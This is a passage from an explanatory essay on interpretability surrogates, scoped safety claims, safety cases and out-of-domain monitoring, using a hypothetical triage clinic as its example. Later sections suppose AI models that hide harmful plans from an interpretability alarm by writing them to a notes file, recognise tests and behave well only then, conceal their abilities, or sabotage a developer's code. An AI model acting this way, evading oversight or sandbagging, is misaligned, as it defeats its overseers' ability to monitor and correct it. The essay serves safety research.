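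The paper calls the quick check "sampling-based", but the check never samples from the region around the images. The table therefore shows that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement in the region around them. It doesn't show how often a circuit would agree with the network throughout that region if its builder had tested thousands of randomly altered images, as Ecertify would. Such a circuit would probably do so more often, though the builder still couldn't rule out small areas of disagreement.

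The result also depends on how agreement is measured. For the digits, 19.2% of the quick-check circuits kept the correct class's score within 2 points of the network's. When Hadad and colleagues instead built circuits to preserve at least half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73.0% did so. When all ten scores had to stay within 4 points, only 6.0% did.

Widening the region makes the surrogate more complex. When each pixel could change by up to 0.005, the verified digit circuits averaged 14.5 of the network's 31 neurons. At 0.05, they averaged 28.8, and none of the quick-check circuits held. On the runway images, the verified circuits grew to 7.9 of 8 filters when the allowed change rose to 0.01. A proof over a wide domain is of little use if the only circuit that passes is nearly the whole network.

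Even the successful proofs cover very little. Each circuit's guarantee covers three images of the same class and their close neighbours, and the digit network has only 10,479 parameters. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so the worst cases are thought to take time exponential in the network's size. Work on spreading verification over many GPUs may allow larger networks, but more hardware doesn't remove the exponential growth.

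### Compact proofs

For a small enough task, the domain can be every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The one-line program "return the largest number" is always right, so the same proof also gives a minimum fidelity for that program as a surrogate for the network.

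Gross and colleagues could have run each network on every input, but this approach soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A 300-word clinic message drawn from a 20,000-word vocabulary has 20,000³⁰⁰ possibilities. They therefore used what they had learned about the mechanism to shorten the proof. Each network has one attention head, which copies whatever it attends to. It attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

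A proof based on the network's structure reduces the check to inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 12, 40, 7, 31, the simpler inputs keep the 40 and the final 31 and fill the other places with a single repeated number from the list or with more 40s. If the network gives 40 for all of these, it must also give 40 for the original. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with rough approximations and assume the worst about the rest.

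| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar cases and assume the worst within each | 2 million | 70.2% |
| One of the versions with cruder approximations | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All four guarantees hold for the same networks, which are right 99.92% of the time on average. The lower figures come from shorter proofs, which give looser bounds. The guarantees cover only average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3% doesn't identify the inputs on which the network might be wrong.

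Much of the loss comes from bounding parts of a calculation separately. The worst case for one part may occur when the last number is 5, and for another when it is 60, although no input has both. The 70.2% proof reduces this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. Without that step, the guarantee was 34.9%.

The explanation's quality also affects the guarantee. One approximation treats attention as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fit this approximation better. A proof that uses an explanation can therefore also test it.

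### Why small errors accumulate

A proof has to allow for the worst case of whatever an explanation omits, even if the omitted part looks like noise. Suppose the explanation omits 100 small effects, each shifting a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. In the worst case they all point the same way and the total is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the omitted effects will almost never change it in practice, but proving that they can't requires an argument that rules out the worst case.

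Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices behind the attention scores. Approximating their product directly caused only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

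Depth makes the problem worse, because each layer can magnify the errors of the one before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a bound of the form

error after this layer ≤ *K* × error after the previous layer + new error,

where *K* is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between its inputs. If *K* is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. The actual error may be tiny, since few inputs are stretched by the maximum at every layer.

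That paper tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for each model. It shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a single set of features trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers. The method works in principle for any model that has a crosscoder. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, it gave meaningful bounds within individual MLP layers but none for the whole model. The error comes partly from features that act on the same neuron at once. When training penalised such overlaps, the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, up from 10%. Stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse.

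In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described both compact proofs and verified circuits as methods for small models.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the noise instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has since tested a version of this idea in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The method calculates a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs. It summarizes the distribution of activations at one layer by its averages, correlations and some finer statistics, calculates the same statistics for the next layer, and continues to the output. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases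 by a factor of over 100. The advantage grew for rarer events, which random samples tend to miss.

This method could eventually help with surrogates, since it could estimate the average difference between two models. Wu and colleagues have already used their estimates to train one network to imitate another of a different width. Apart from such simple training experiments, however, they have so far analysed only networks with random weights, and their estimates carry no guarantee for any particular network. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. One can be written for a board game or a simulated environment but not for patients' messages, so the clinic's developers still have to collect real messages and compare the labels.

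## Using each form of claim in a safety argument

Suppose the tests gave the developers good evidence that the rule list and the network agree inside the declared domain. The clinic's managers want to use that evidence to show that the network is safe. Their main worry is that the network will label a message about chest pain as routine, because then nobody would open it for hours. The doctor has read the rule list and confirmed that it never labels such a message as routine. But the network sorts the messages, so the managers need an argument that her finding also holds for the network.

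### The two arguments

The global argument has one premise about the match:

1. The network and the rule list give every message the same label.

Therefore the network never labels a message about chest pain as routine.

The scoped argument has two:

1. The network and the rule list give the same label to every message in the declared domain.
2. Every message that the clinic receives lies in the declared domain.

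Therefore the network never labels a message about chest pain that the clinic receives as routine.

Both arguments are valid. The scoped argument's weaker conclusion is enough for the clinic, because a message nobody sends can't harm a patient. We call the scoped argument's extra premise the coverage premise.

The global argument has no coverage premise, but the managers still have to ask whether the clinic's messages stay inside the domain. The developers compared the two models on a few thousand spring messages, which supports a match on similar messages. To claim a match on every message, they have to assume that the models also agree on messages unlike any they tested. This assumption is harmless if the clinic's messages all stay inside the domain, because the argument never uses it. If some fall outside, the conclusion about those messages depends entirely on the assumption, for which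 the developers have no evidence.

The exception is a match proved for every possible input, as with the table for the small squaring network. Nobody has such a proof for a network that reads patients' messages, and the experiments with brackets and program code showed that a match on familiar inputs may not extend to new ones.

Stating the coverage premise also lets more people check the argument. A manager who knows nothing about neural networks, but has just agreed to take on child patients from September, can see that the premise will soon be false. The global argument has no such premise for her to correct, and it omits the setting, which a safety case is supposed to specify.

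The coverage premise can sometimes be narrower than "every message". The required domain for the argument about chest pain is chest-pain messages, so a Portuguese message about a repeat prescription doesn't affect it. But the clinic also worries about strokes, overdoses and feverish babies, and each has its own required domain.

### Counting the messages outside the domain

In practice, the models will disagree on a few messages inside the domain, and a few messages will fall outside it. To see how much each problem matters, let *c* be the share of incoming messages that lie in the domain and *e* the highest disagreement rate there. Every message is either inside or outside, so

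total disagreement = (rate inside × *c*) + (rate outside × (1 − *c*)) ≤ *e* × *c* + (1 − *c*).

The last step replaces the rate outside with 100%, because nobody has measured it.

Suppose the clinic receives 1,000,000 messages, 2% of them lie outside the domain, and the disagreement rate inside is at most 0.1%:

| Messages | Number | Highest possible disagreement rate | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
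| Inside the domain | 980,000 | 0.1% | 980 |
| Outside the domain | 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 20,980 |

The 2% of messages outside the domain account for 95% of the possible disagreements. If the developers improved the rule list until it matched the network perfectly inside the domain, the limit on disagreements would fall only to 20,000. If they instead halved the share of messages outside the domain, it would fall to 10,990. Messages inside and outside the domain would contribute equally to the limit only if about one message in a thousand lay outside.

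A manager who relied on the global claim would apply the 0.1% rate to all the messages and expect at most 1,000 disagreements. This leaves out the other 19,980, because the manager has assumed that the rate holds for every message.

The real number could still be close to 1,000, since the models may agree on most of the messages outside the domain. The developers can lower the limit by testing how often the models disagree on those messages. If 12,000 of them are in Spanish, and a test shows that the models disagree on at most 1% of such messages, these contribute at most 120 disagreements instead of 12,000. The new limit is 980 + 120 + 8,000 = 9,100. In effect, the developers have added Spanish messages to the domain with their own disagreement rate.

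The disagreement rate inside the domain also has to hold for the mix of messages that arrives. When the maternity service opened, that rate rose from 0.1% to 3%. At 3%, messages inside the domain could produce 29,400 disagreements, which is more than the total number of messages outside it.

### Disagreements on dangerous messages

The managers care about some disagreements far more than others. Suppose 0.5% of messages are about chest pain both inside the domain (4,900 messages) and outside it (100 messages). The average claim allows 980 disagreements inside the domain, and it allows all of them to be about chest pain. In that case the models would disagree on 20% of the chest-pain messages inside the domain.

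The disagreement rate within a group can be as high as *e* divided by the group's share of the domain. For chest pain, this is 0.1% / 0.5% = 20%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the domain or less, the limit is 100%, so the claim about average disagreement gives no information about that group.

The rule list never labels a chest-pain message as routine, so it disagrees with the network whenever the network makes that mistake. Its fidelity on the failures that the doctor fears is therefore zero, however high its overall fidelity is. J-Miner's rules had a milder version of this problem.

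The developers can deal with this by testing chest-pain messages separately. As before, 3,000 tests inside the domain without a disagreement would support a disagreement rate of at most 0.1%, or about 5 of the 4,900 messages there. All 100 messages outside the domain could still go wrong, so the limit for chest pain is about 105.

Separate tests work for dangers that the doctor can name and that a clinic sees every week, but they work less well if a single failure could be a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers could argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers have to show that the probability of one stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%, over the whole period they want to run the system. Suppose the system handles a million inputs in that period and one disagreement on the wrong input is enough to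 cause a catastrophe. Then the rate of such disagreements has to be below about one in a billion, and the developers would need about 3 billion random test inputs without a disagreement to support that claim.

Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for rare inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically. If one in 100,000 inputs is a black swan, a random test of 3,000 inputs has a 97% chance of including none, but a million inputs in deployment would include about ten.

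### The coverage premise in two proposals

Proposals for AI safety cases often have the same two parts as the scoped argument, even when they don't involve surrogates. In what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, developers concede that a system could cause a catastrophe but argue that it won't, because it behaves as intended. They must show that the system behaved well in reliable tests across a wide variety of circumstances, and that it will still behave well in deployment. Clymer and colleagues warn that distribution shift could make the second part hard to justify.

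Their example is that users may collectively try much harder than the evaluators did to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A table of written conditions wouldn't reveal this kind of shift, because a jailbreak can be in English, under 300 words and from an adult. The clinic could face a milder version if patients learn that mentioning breathing gets a faster answer and start doing so in every message. Each message would still be in the declared domain, but the developers would have tested few like it.

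Clymer and colleagues also describe inability arguments, in which developers try to show that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. These arguments also need a coverage premise, but about strategies instead of inputs. The evidence comes from a red team, a group that plays the attacker and designs tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones. The developers then have to argue that the red team is roughly as good at finding dangerous strategies as real users and the system itself, which Clymer and colleagues list as a condition.

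*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes assume-guarantee contracts, a method adapted from engineering, for language-model agents. Each safety component has a contract that pairs an assumption about its inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. The guarantee holds with a stated probability if the assumption holds, and there is no guarantee otherwise.

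Their example is a robot in a care home, told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if anyone needs it. One component first checks the plan against the user's intentions and the home's policies, a second then checks whether current conditions lie inside the operational design domain, and a third controls the robot's movements. Each component assumes what the previous one guarantees. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to room 12 is badly lit but still inside the domain, as long as the robot stays below a set speed. Acting outside the domain "invalidates all downstream guarantees", even if the robot is physically able to do the task.

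The clinic could write its own argument as two contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The message came through the clinic's website | The message is in the declared domain | 98% |
| Rule list | The message is in the declared domain | The rule list and the network give it the same label | 99.9% |

Bensalem and colleagues use the chain rule of probability to combine contracts, multiplying each probability by the next. Here that gives 98% × 99.9% = 97.902%, which leaves 2.098%, or 20,980 messages in a million, the same limit as before. They also give a cruder method that needs only each component's overall failure rate and adds these rates together. Here that gives 2% + 0.1% = 2.1%, or 21,000 messages in a million.

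When the guarantee is void, the clinic has lost its reason for trusting the label, though the network may still be right about the message. The contract form also doesn't supply the 98%. Bensalem and colleagues list two relevant problems as unsolved: estimating the probabilities from records that aren't independent of one another, and keeping the contracts useful as conditions drift. The software may also misjudge whether the assumption holds, as when a mother writes about her two-year-old from her own account. Messages wrongly accepted in this way count toward the 2%, whether or not the clinic detects them.

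### Watching for harmful plans

In the clinic's argument, people read the surrogate once, before deployment. A readable model could instead run alongside the network as an alarm. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of possible safety cases for models at a capability level it calls ASL-4, and one of them, by Roger Grosse, relies on interpretability. He called the sketches hypothetical examples and said that none of them fully deals with the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work.

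The interpretability sketch uses sparse autoencoders or similar tools. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs a layer's activations instead of predicting the layer's output from its input. Its few active features give people a readable description of the network's internal state. The developers look for highly concerning features, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them in deployment. If these features activate more than a few times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

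This argument has a match premise and a coverage premise too:

1. In the situations that the developers studied, the feature activates whenever the model forms a harmful plan.
2. The same holds in any situation where the model would form such a plan in deployment.

The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how developers would find the features in the first place. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data. A feature of high concern should almost never activate in ordinary use, because the developers would withdraw the model if it did. The developers therefore have to look for it in other data, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several sources:

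| Where to look | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model, before safety training | The features may not carry over to the later version |
| Transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write | The model may represent its own plans differently |
| The model itself, with instructions to misbehave | A safe model should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when told to |
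| The model itself, after researchers alter its internal activity | Features from the altered model may not apply to the unaltered one |
| Harmless deception, such as playing a dishonest car salesman | The same feature may not activate when the model lies about code it has sabotaged |

All of these depend on features from one kind of situation working in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely but would find it difficult to become highly confident. A direct test would need model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a known way. He thought researchers could feasibly make one by poisoning the training data, but that a realistic one that schemes against its developers would be hard to make. Researchers could also wait to catch a real schemer and study it, which he called a risky game.

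Anthropic's researchers agreed that finding these features was an open problem and might not be possible. They added that there might be no single feature that is a reliable enough sign, in which case developers could use circuits or a rule that combines features. For example, the alarm could sound when a feature for a harmful plan is active and features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not.

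A combined rule should reduce false alarms from models that are only writing a thriller, but it doesn't answer Goldowsky-Dill's question about deployment, because every feature in the rule has to keep its meaning in the new situation. If the fiction features also activated when a model treated its own plan as a story, the rule would suppress a correct alarm.

The coverage premise affects how much a quiet alarm should reassure anyone. Suppose the developers start with a 10% suspicion that the model will form a harmful plan during its first year, and the alarm never sounds by mistake. After a year of silence, the remaining suspicion depends on how often the alarm would have caught such a plan:

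| Chance that the alarm catches the plan | Suspicion after a silent year |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

In the first row, for example, there is a 10% × 10% = 1% chance that the plan exists and escapes detection, and a 90% chance that there is no plan, so the suspicion is 1 / 91. The developers can't tell from a silent year which row they are in, because the alarm is usually silent in all three. They have to learn that from the tests, which used other situations.

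### Behaviour that nobody can test

Safety teams have good reason to find scoped claims unsatisfying. Suppose a model that writes code for its developer would insert a hidden flaw only if it had real access to the servers that will run its successor. Testers can imitate that situation, but a capable model may recognise the imitation and behave well. If it does, the feared behaviour lies outside the domain that testers can examine. A scoped claim about that domain could be true and well supported but give no information about the danger that prompted the safety case.

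The behaviour can also be hidden inside the domain, because an ordinary message containing a trigger, such as the drug code mentioned earlier, meets all of the clinic's written conditions.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has expressed a similar worry. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes his view that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

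The objection applies equally to global claims. If the developers never tested the model with real access to the servers, a claim that the surrogate matches it everywhere also lacks evidence for that case. With a scoped claim, reviewers can at least see where the evidence ends. That is a good reason to prefer scoped claims, but the choice of wording doesn't make the model any less dangerous.

Developers can also try to bring the feared behaviour into the domain by building model organisms, or look for warning signs that already appear on familiar inputs. The warning signs worked for the networks that judged strings of parentheses, but only because the researchers could check them against the networks' behaviour on new strings. Developers can't run that check on a model that hides its behaviour from tests.

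The most useful reply is to cover the untested situations with a different argument. The clinic can have a nurse read any message outside the domain, so that a wrong label does no harm. For an advanced model, the developers can argue that it lacks the skill to carry out the harmful plan, or they can make what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, that monitoring and limited access would stop it. Neither argument requires predicting what the model will try to do in an untested situation, but both require a good estimate of what it can do, and that estimate can be too low if the model conceals its abilities.

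Feakins and colleagues would add reasons from earlier in development. They criticise safety cases for frontier AI, including the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, for concentrating on whether tests find a problem just before release. They point to aircraft, which people trust partly because of test flights but also because engineers made careful choices throughout the design. Following this advice, the clinic could design the network to label messages "urgent" by default and to mark one as routine only on positive evidence. This would give some protection on messages that nobody foresaw, although the network could still find false evidence that they were routine.

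With these additions, the surrogate only has to support the part of the safety case that covers familiar inputs. The developers need separate reasons for the rest.

### What current risk reports rest on

Developers of frontier models already publish arguments of this general kind. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". It concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and bases its assessment of the model on four claims:

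| Subject of the claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Prior expectations | Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training |
| Alignment assessment | Tests before release for dangerous goals |
| Inability to undermine that assessment | Seven kinds, including tests of sabotage skills, exercises with model organisms and exploratory interpretability |
| Limited abilities | Limits on hidden reasoning and on long software tasks |

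Interpretability is thus one of seven supports for one of the four claims, and Anthropic describes it as exploratory. None of the four claims is that a readable model matches the network, everywhere or on a stated domain. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview similarly grouped its evidence under background expectations, monitoring of the training process, and relevant capabilities such as keeping secrets.

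The February report addresses the coverage premise in an appendix, which cites Opus 4.6's resemblance to earlier models as a reason to worry less about shifts between testing and deployment. This argument is reasonable while each model differs only modestly from the last, but it becomes weaker after a large jump in ability.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a longer argument, with eight main claims, that distinguishes two kinds of severe misalignment Anthropic might not know about. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour generally, and Anthropic judges it "very unlikely", based partly on the alignment assessment. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in some situations. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from it is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

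The difference in wording fits the two premises. Tests across many situations have a fair chance of catching a problem that appears nearly everywhere, so Anthropic can argue that it isn't there. The tests may miss a problem that appears in only a few situations, so there Anthropic relies on limiting the damage. It also lists as limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

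METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had raised that second problem in March in its review of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might notice it was being tested.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR then examined the August report's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

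Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

On this reading, the low risk rests mostly on an inability argument, which weakens as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments, move to control arguments, and rely more on trustworthiness as systems became more capable. A surrogate that matches the network could contribute to a trustworthiness argument, but Jurkovic and colleagues reached their conclusion about current models without needing one.

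## Detecting that deployment has left the domain, and responding

In September the clinic begins to treat children, and the coverage premise becomes false, as the manager foresaw. Other things change that autumn too, and each affects the scoped claim differently:

| Change | In the clinic's case | Effect on the scoped claim |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Parents write about their children | Still true, but doesn't cover these messages |
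| New proportions of old kinds | Pregnancy messages grow from 1% to 30% | A worst-case claim holds; an average claim weakens |
| A changed network | The developers retrain the network | Void until they test again |
| The same network in new surroundings | Software attaches the patient's medical record to each message | Still true of messages alone, which the network no longer receives |

Only retraining voids the claim outright, because it replaces the network that the rule list was compared with. If the retraining was light, the old and new networks probably agree on most messages, but nobody can state a rate until the developers repeat the comparison.

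The attached records are easier to overlook because the network's weights have not changed. The way the software uses a label can also change. If it starts to answer messages labelled routine automatically, no nurse reads them later in the day, so a wrong label does more harm. The rule list still matches the network, but the managers have to redo the safety argument.

Some researchers call this a scaffolding shift, after the software that surrounds a model. It can also undermine claims about a model's internals. Suppose a developer relies on the alarm for harmful plans and then gives the model a file for notes. The model could write the plan one line at a time and read back only the line it needs, so its internal state would never contain enough of the plan to set off the alarm.

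Software can detect a changed network without looking at any messages, by comparing the network's file with the version named in the claim. It can detect new surroundings in the same way, using a log of settings. If an outside company hosts the network, the clinic can resend the same 1,000 stored messages every night and check whether the scores have changed. New kinds of input are harder to detect because the software has to judge every message.

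### Checking whether an input is in the domain

Software can monitor deployment by checking each message against the clinic's written conditions and sending any message that fails one to a nurse. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, develop such rules for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it to conditions that could cause it. They set a limit for each condition in measurable terms, such as centimetres of rain per hour, then refine the limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives.

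People can read the resulting rules and object to them. For fast driving in heavy rain, one pair of rules puts the car inside the domain if the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside if it is higher. Elsewhere the paper measures fog by visibility in metres, and on that scale these rules would allow the car to drive in thick fog but not in clearer air. Either the tree has learned a chance pattern in the simulations or higher values mean thicker fog here. A detector based on a network's activations could contain a similar mistake that nobody would see.

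A detector of unusual inputs can flag conditions that nobody thought to write a rule for. It learns which activations familiar inputs produce inside a network and flags inputs whose activations look different. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier and recorded the average feature activations for each class. If the classifier labels a new image a goldfish, the detector compares the image's feature activations with the goldfish averages and flags the image if they differ too much.

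The threshold was set so that 5% of familiar images caused a false alarm. In tests on a vision transformer, the detector still missed an average of 26.4% of images of unfamiliar things across eight test sets, the lowest average among the eight methods compared. The miss rate was only 3.5% for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, but 83.8% for the hardest set. Detectors of this kind are therefore weakest on inputs that resemble familiar ones, such as a mother's message about her child's fever, which may read much like one about her own fever.

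*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model monitors on seven kinds of misbehaviour kept out of the monitors' training data. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures on average. Adding two detectors of unusual inputs raised this to 45.7%. For insecure code and two kinds of deception about tool use, the combination caught at most 2.2%.

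One of the two detectors averages how improbable each word is under a language model trained on familiar conversations. A few strange words in a long conversation hardly change that average, so in the clinic, an unfamiliar drug code in a 200-word message could go undetected.

The other detector measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the centre of the familiar ones. When Feng and colleagues combined it with the classifier, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. They count these flags as false alarms because their monitor is meant to detect misbehaviour. In a monitor of the clinic's domain, the same flags would be correct detections, since Swahili is outside that domain.

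After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the monitor flagged only 7.6%. This reduces false alarms, but it would be a mistake for the clinic, because even if the rule list and the network agreed on all 20 messages, that would support only a disagreement rate below about 14%. The developers should test a new kind of message and add it to the domain before they train the detector to accept it.

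### Using the surrogate as its own monitor

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder tries to reproduce a layer's values, so software can measure its error on each input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine this error with a measure of how unusual the active features are:

energy score = (reconstruction error / *s*) + Σ *z*ᵢ log[(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ].

Here *s* is the median error on the training data, *z*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* activates, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. A feature active on one training example in ten adds 2.2 times its strength to the score, while one active on one in a thousand adds 6.9 times.

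Suresh and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model trained on children's stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, the autoencoder used nearly 30% more features to describe one layer's activity. Software can calculate the score before the model replies, so it could hold back an unfamiliar prompt.

A high score is good evidence that the surrogate approximates the network poorly on an input, but a low score is weaker evidence that the two match, since their mechanisms may still differ and small errors can grow in later layers.

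The clinic's rule list does not produce a reconstruction error, but it takes little compute to run, so the software could apply it to every message and send a nurse any message that it and the network label differently. This would catch every label disagreement, inside or outside the domain, but not messages to which both models give the same wrong label. The doctor approved the rules with adults in mind, so the rule list and the network might both label a message about a feverish baby as routine. So the clinic still needs to know which messages are outside the domain.

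### Counting what the monitor misses

Suppose that 10% of the clinic's next 1,000,000 messages lie outside the domain. A monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the messages inside:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a nurse | 9,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| Left to the network | 891,000 | 10,000 | 901,000 |

The monitor misses the 10,000 messages in the bottom row. By the earlier coverage bound, the messages left to the network could contain at most 10,900 disagreements, compared with 100,900 without the monitor. The missed messages account for almost all of the 10,900.

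Real monitors may do worse than the one in the example. Applied to the same million messages, the published rates would give these results:

| Monitor | Outside messages that pass unnoticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's example | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Karmacharya and colleagues, average set | 26,400 | 45,000 |
| Karmacharya and colleagues, hardest set | 83,800 | 45,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, best combination | 54,300 | 9,000 |

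These rates come from images and chatbot conversations, and Feng and colleagues were looking for misbehaviour rather than for unfamiliar inputs in general. The rates show only how widely the results can vary.

The clinic's managers can't get the 10,000 figure from a log, because the monitor records only the messages it flags. To estimate it, nurses could read a random sample of the unflagged messages. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would include about 11 from outside the domain.

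The managers can also use the share of messages flagged to estimate how many are outside the domain. When only 2% of messages were outside, the monitor would have flagged 2.8% of all messages, and now it flags 9.9%. If the managers trust the monitor's detection rate (90%) and false-alarm rate (1%), they can calculate the share outside as (9.9% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 10%. A monitor that misses many individual messages can therefore still show that the mix has changed. The calculation fails if the monitor catches the new kind of message less than 90% of the time.

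The nurses also need 3,300 hours to read the 99,000 messages the monitor sends them, at two minutes per message. If the clinic doesn't have those hours, the managers will be tempted to raise the threshold, which reduces the nurses' work but lets more out-of-domain messages through.

### Falling back to something trusted

The clinic falls back on its nurses when the claim of a match doesn't apply. Aircraft engineers have designed an automatic fallback for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. About once a second, the system compares the drone's position and course with those of an approaching aircraft. It then looks up one of five answers in large tables: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

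The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers. A set of small neural networks can approximate them in far less memory but sometimes gives a different answer. Here the networks are the surrogate and the tables are the original they have to match, which reverses the usual roles.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use the network only where they have verified that it agrees with the tables:

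1. They divide the possible situations into boxes, with neighbouring table entries at the corners.
2. For each box, verification programs check whether every answer the network can give there is also one that the tables give there.
3. They store the table entries for each box that fails.
4. In flight, the software finds the box that contains the current situation. If it has table entries for that box, it uses them. Otherwise it asks the network.

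A fast verification program settled many of the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, more precise programs needed two to three days for the rest. In 87% of the boxes the tables give a single answer, so passing the check means the network matches the tables exactly. In the other boxes, the network may give any of the answers found at the corners.

The demonstration covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The full problem has about 37 billion boxes. At the same rate per box, even the fast program would take more than three years on one computer.

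Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built public versions of the hybrid for two simplified systems, one that gives turns and one that gives climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point, meaning every combination of values listed in the tables:

| System | Grid points where the network is right | Memory for networks | Memory for stored table entries |
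|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The stored entries cover all the remaining points, so the combined system is right at every grid point. A worse network would make the system larger but no less safe. Similarly, if the monitor works, a poor surrogate with a narrow domain requires more nursing time from the clinic but is no less safe.

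Christensen and colleagues' guarantee applies only at the grid points. For a situation between two points, their software uses the nearer one. Damour and colleagues' boxes also include everything in between, which makes their domain wider and the verification slower.

An average rate of agreement would have been a poor reason to trust the networks without a fallback. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five widely used ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the correct table entry is "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those where it is a turn. They instead compress the tables into a decision diagram, a kind of decision tree that merges identical branches. The diagram gives exactly the same outputs as the tables, so it needs no fallback.

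The clinic can copy the switch between network and fallback, but it can't make the switch as reliable as the drone's. A drone's situation is a short list of numbers, so if the sensors are accurate, the software can find the right box without guessing. The engineers also treat the tables as correct by definition. The clinic has to judge free text, and its nurses can make mistakes.

### Repairing a transcoder

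While the nurses handle the new messages, the developers can try to extend the surrogate. They would refit a rule list with the new messages included. Retraining a transcoder can take hours, but *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that takes seconds.

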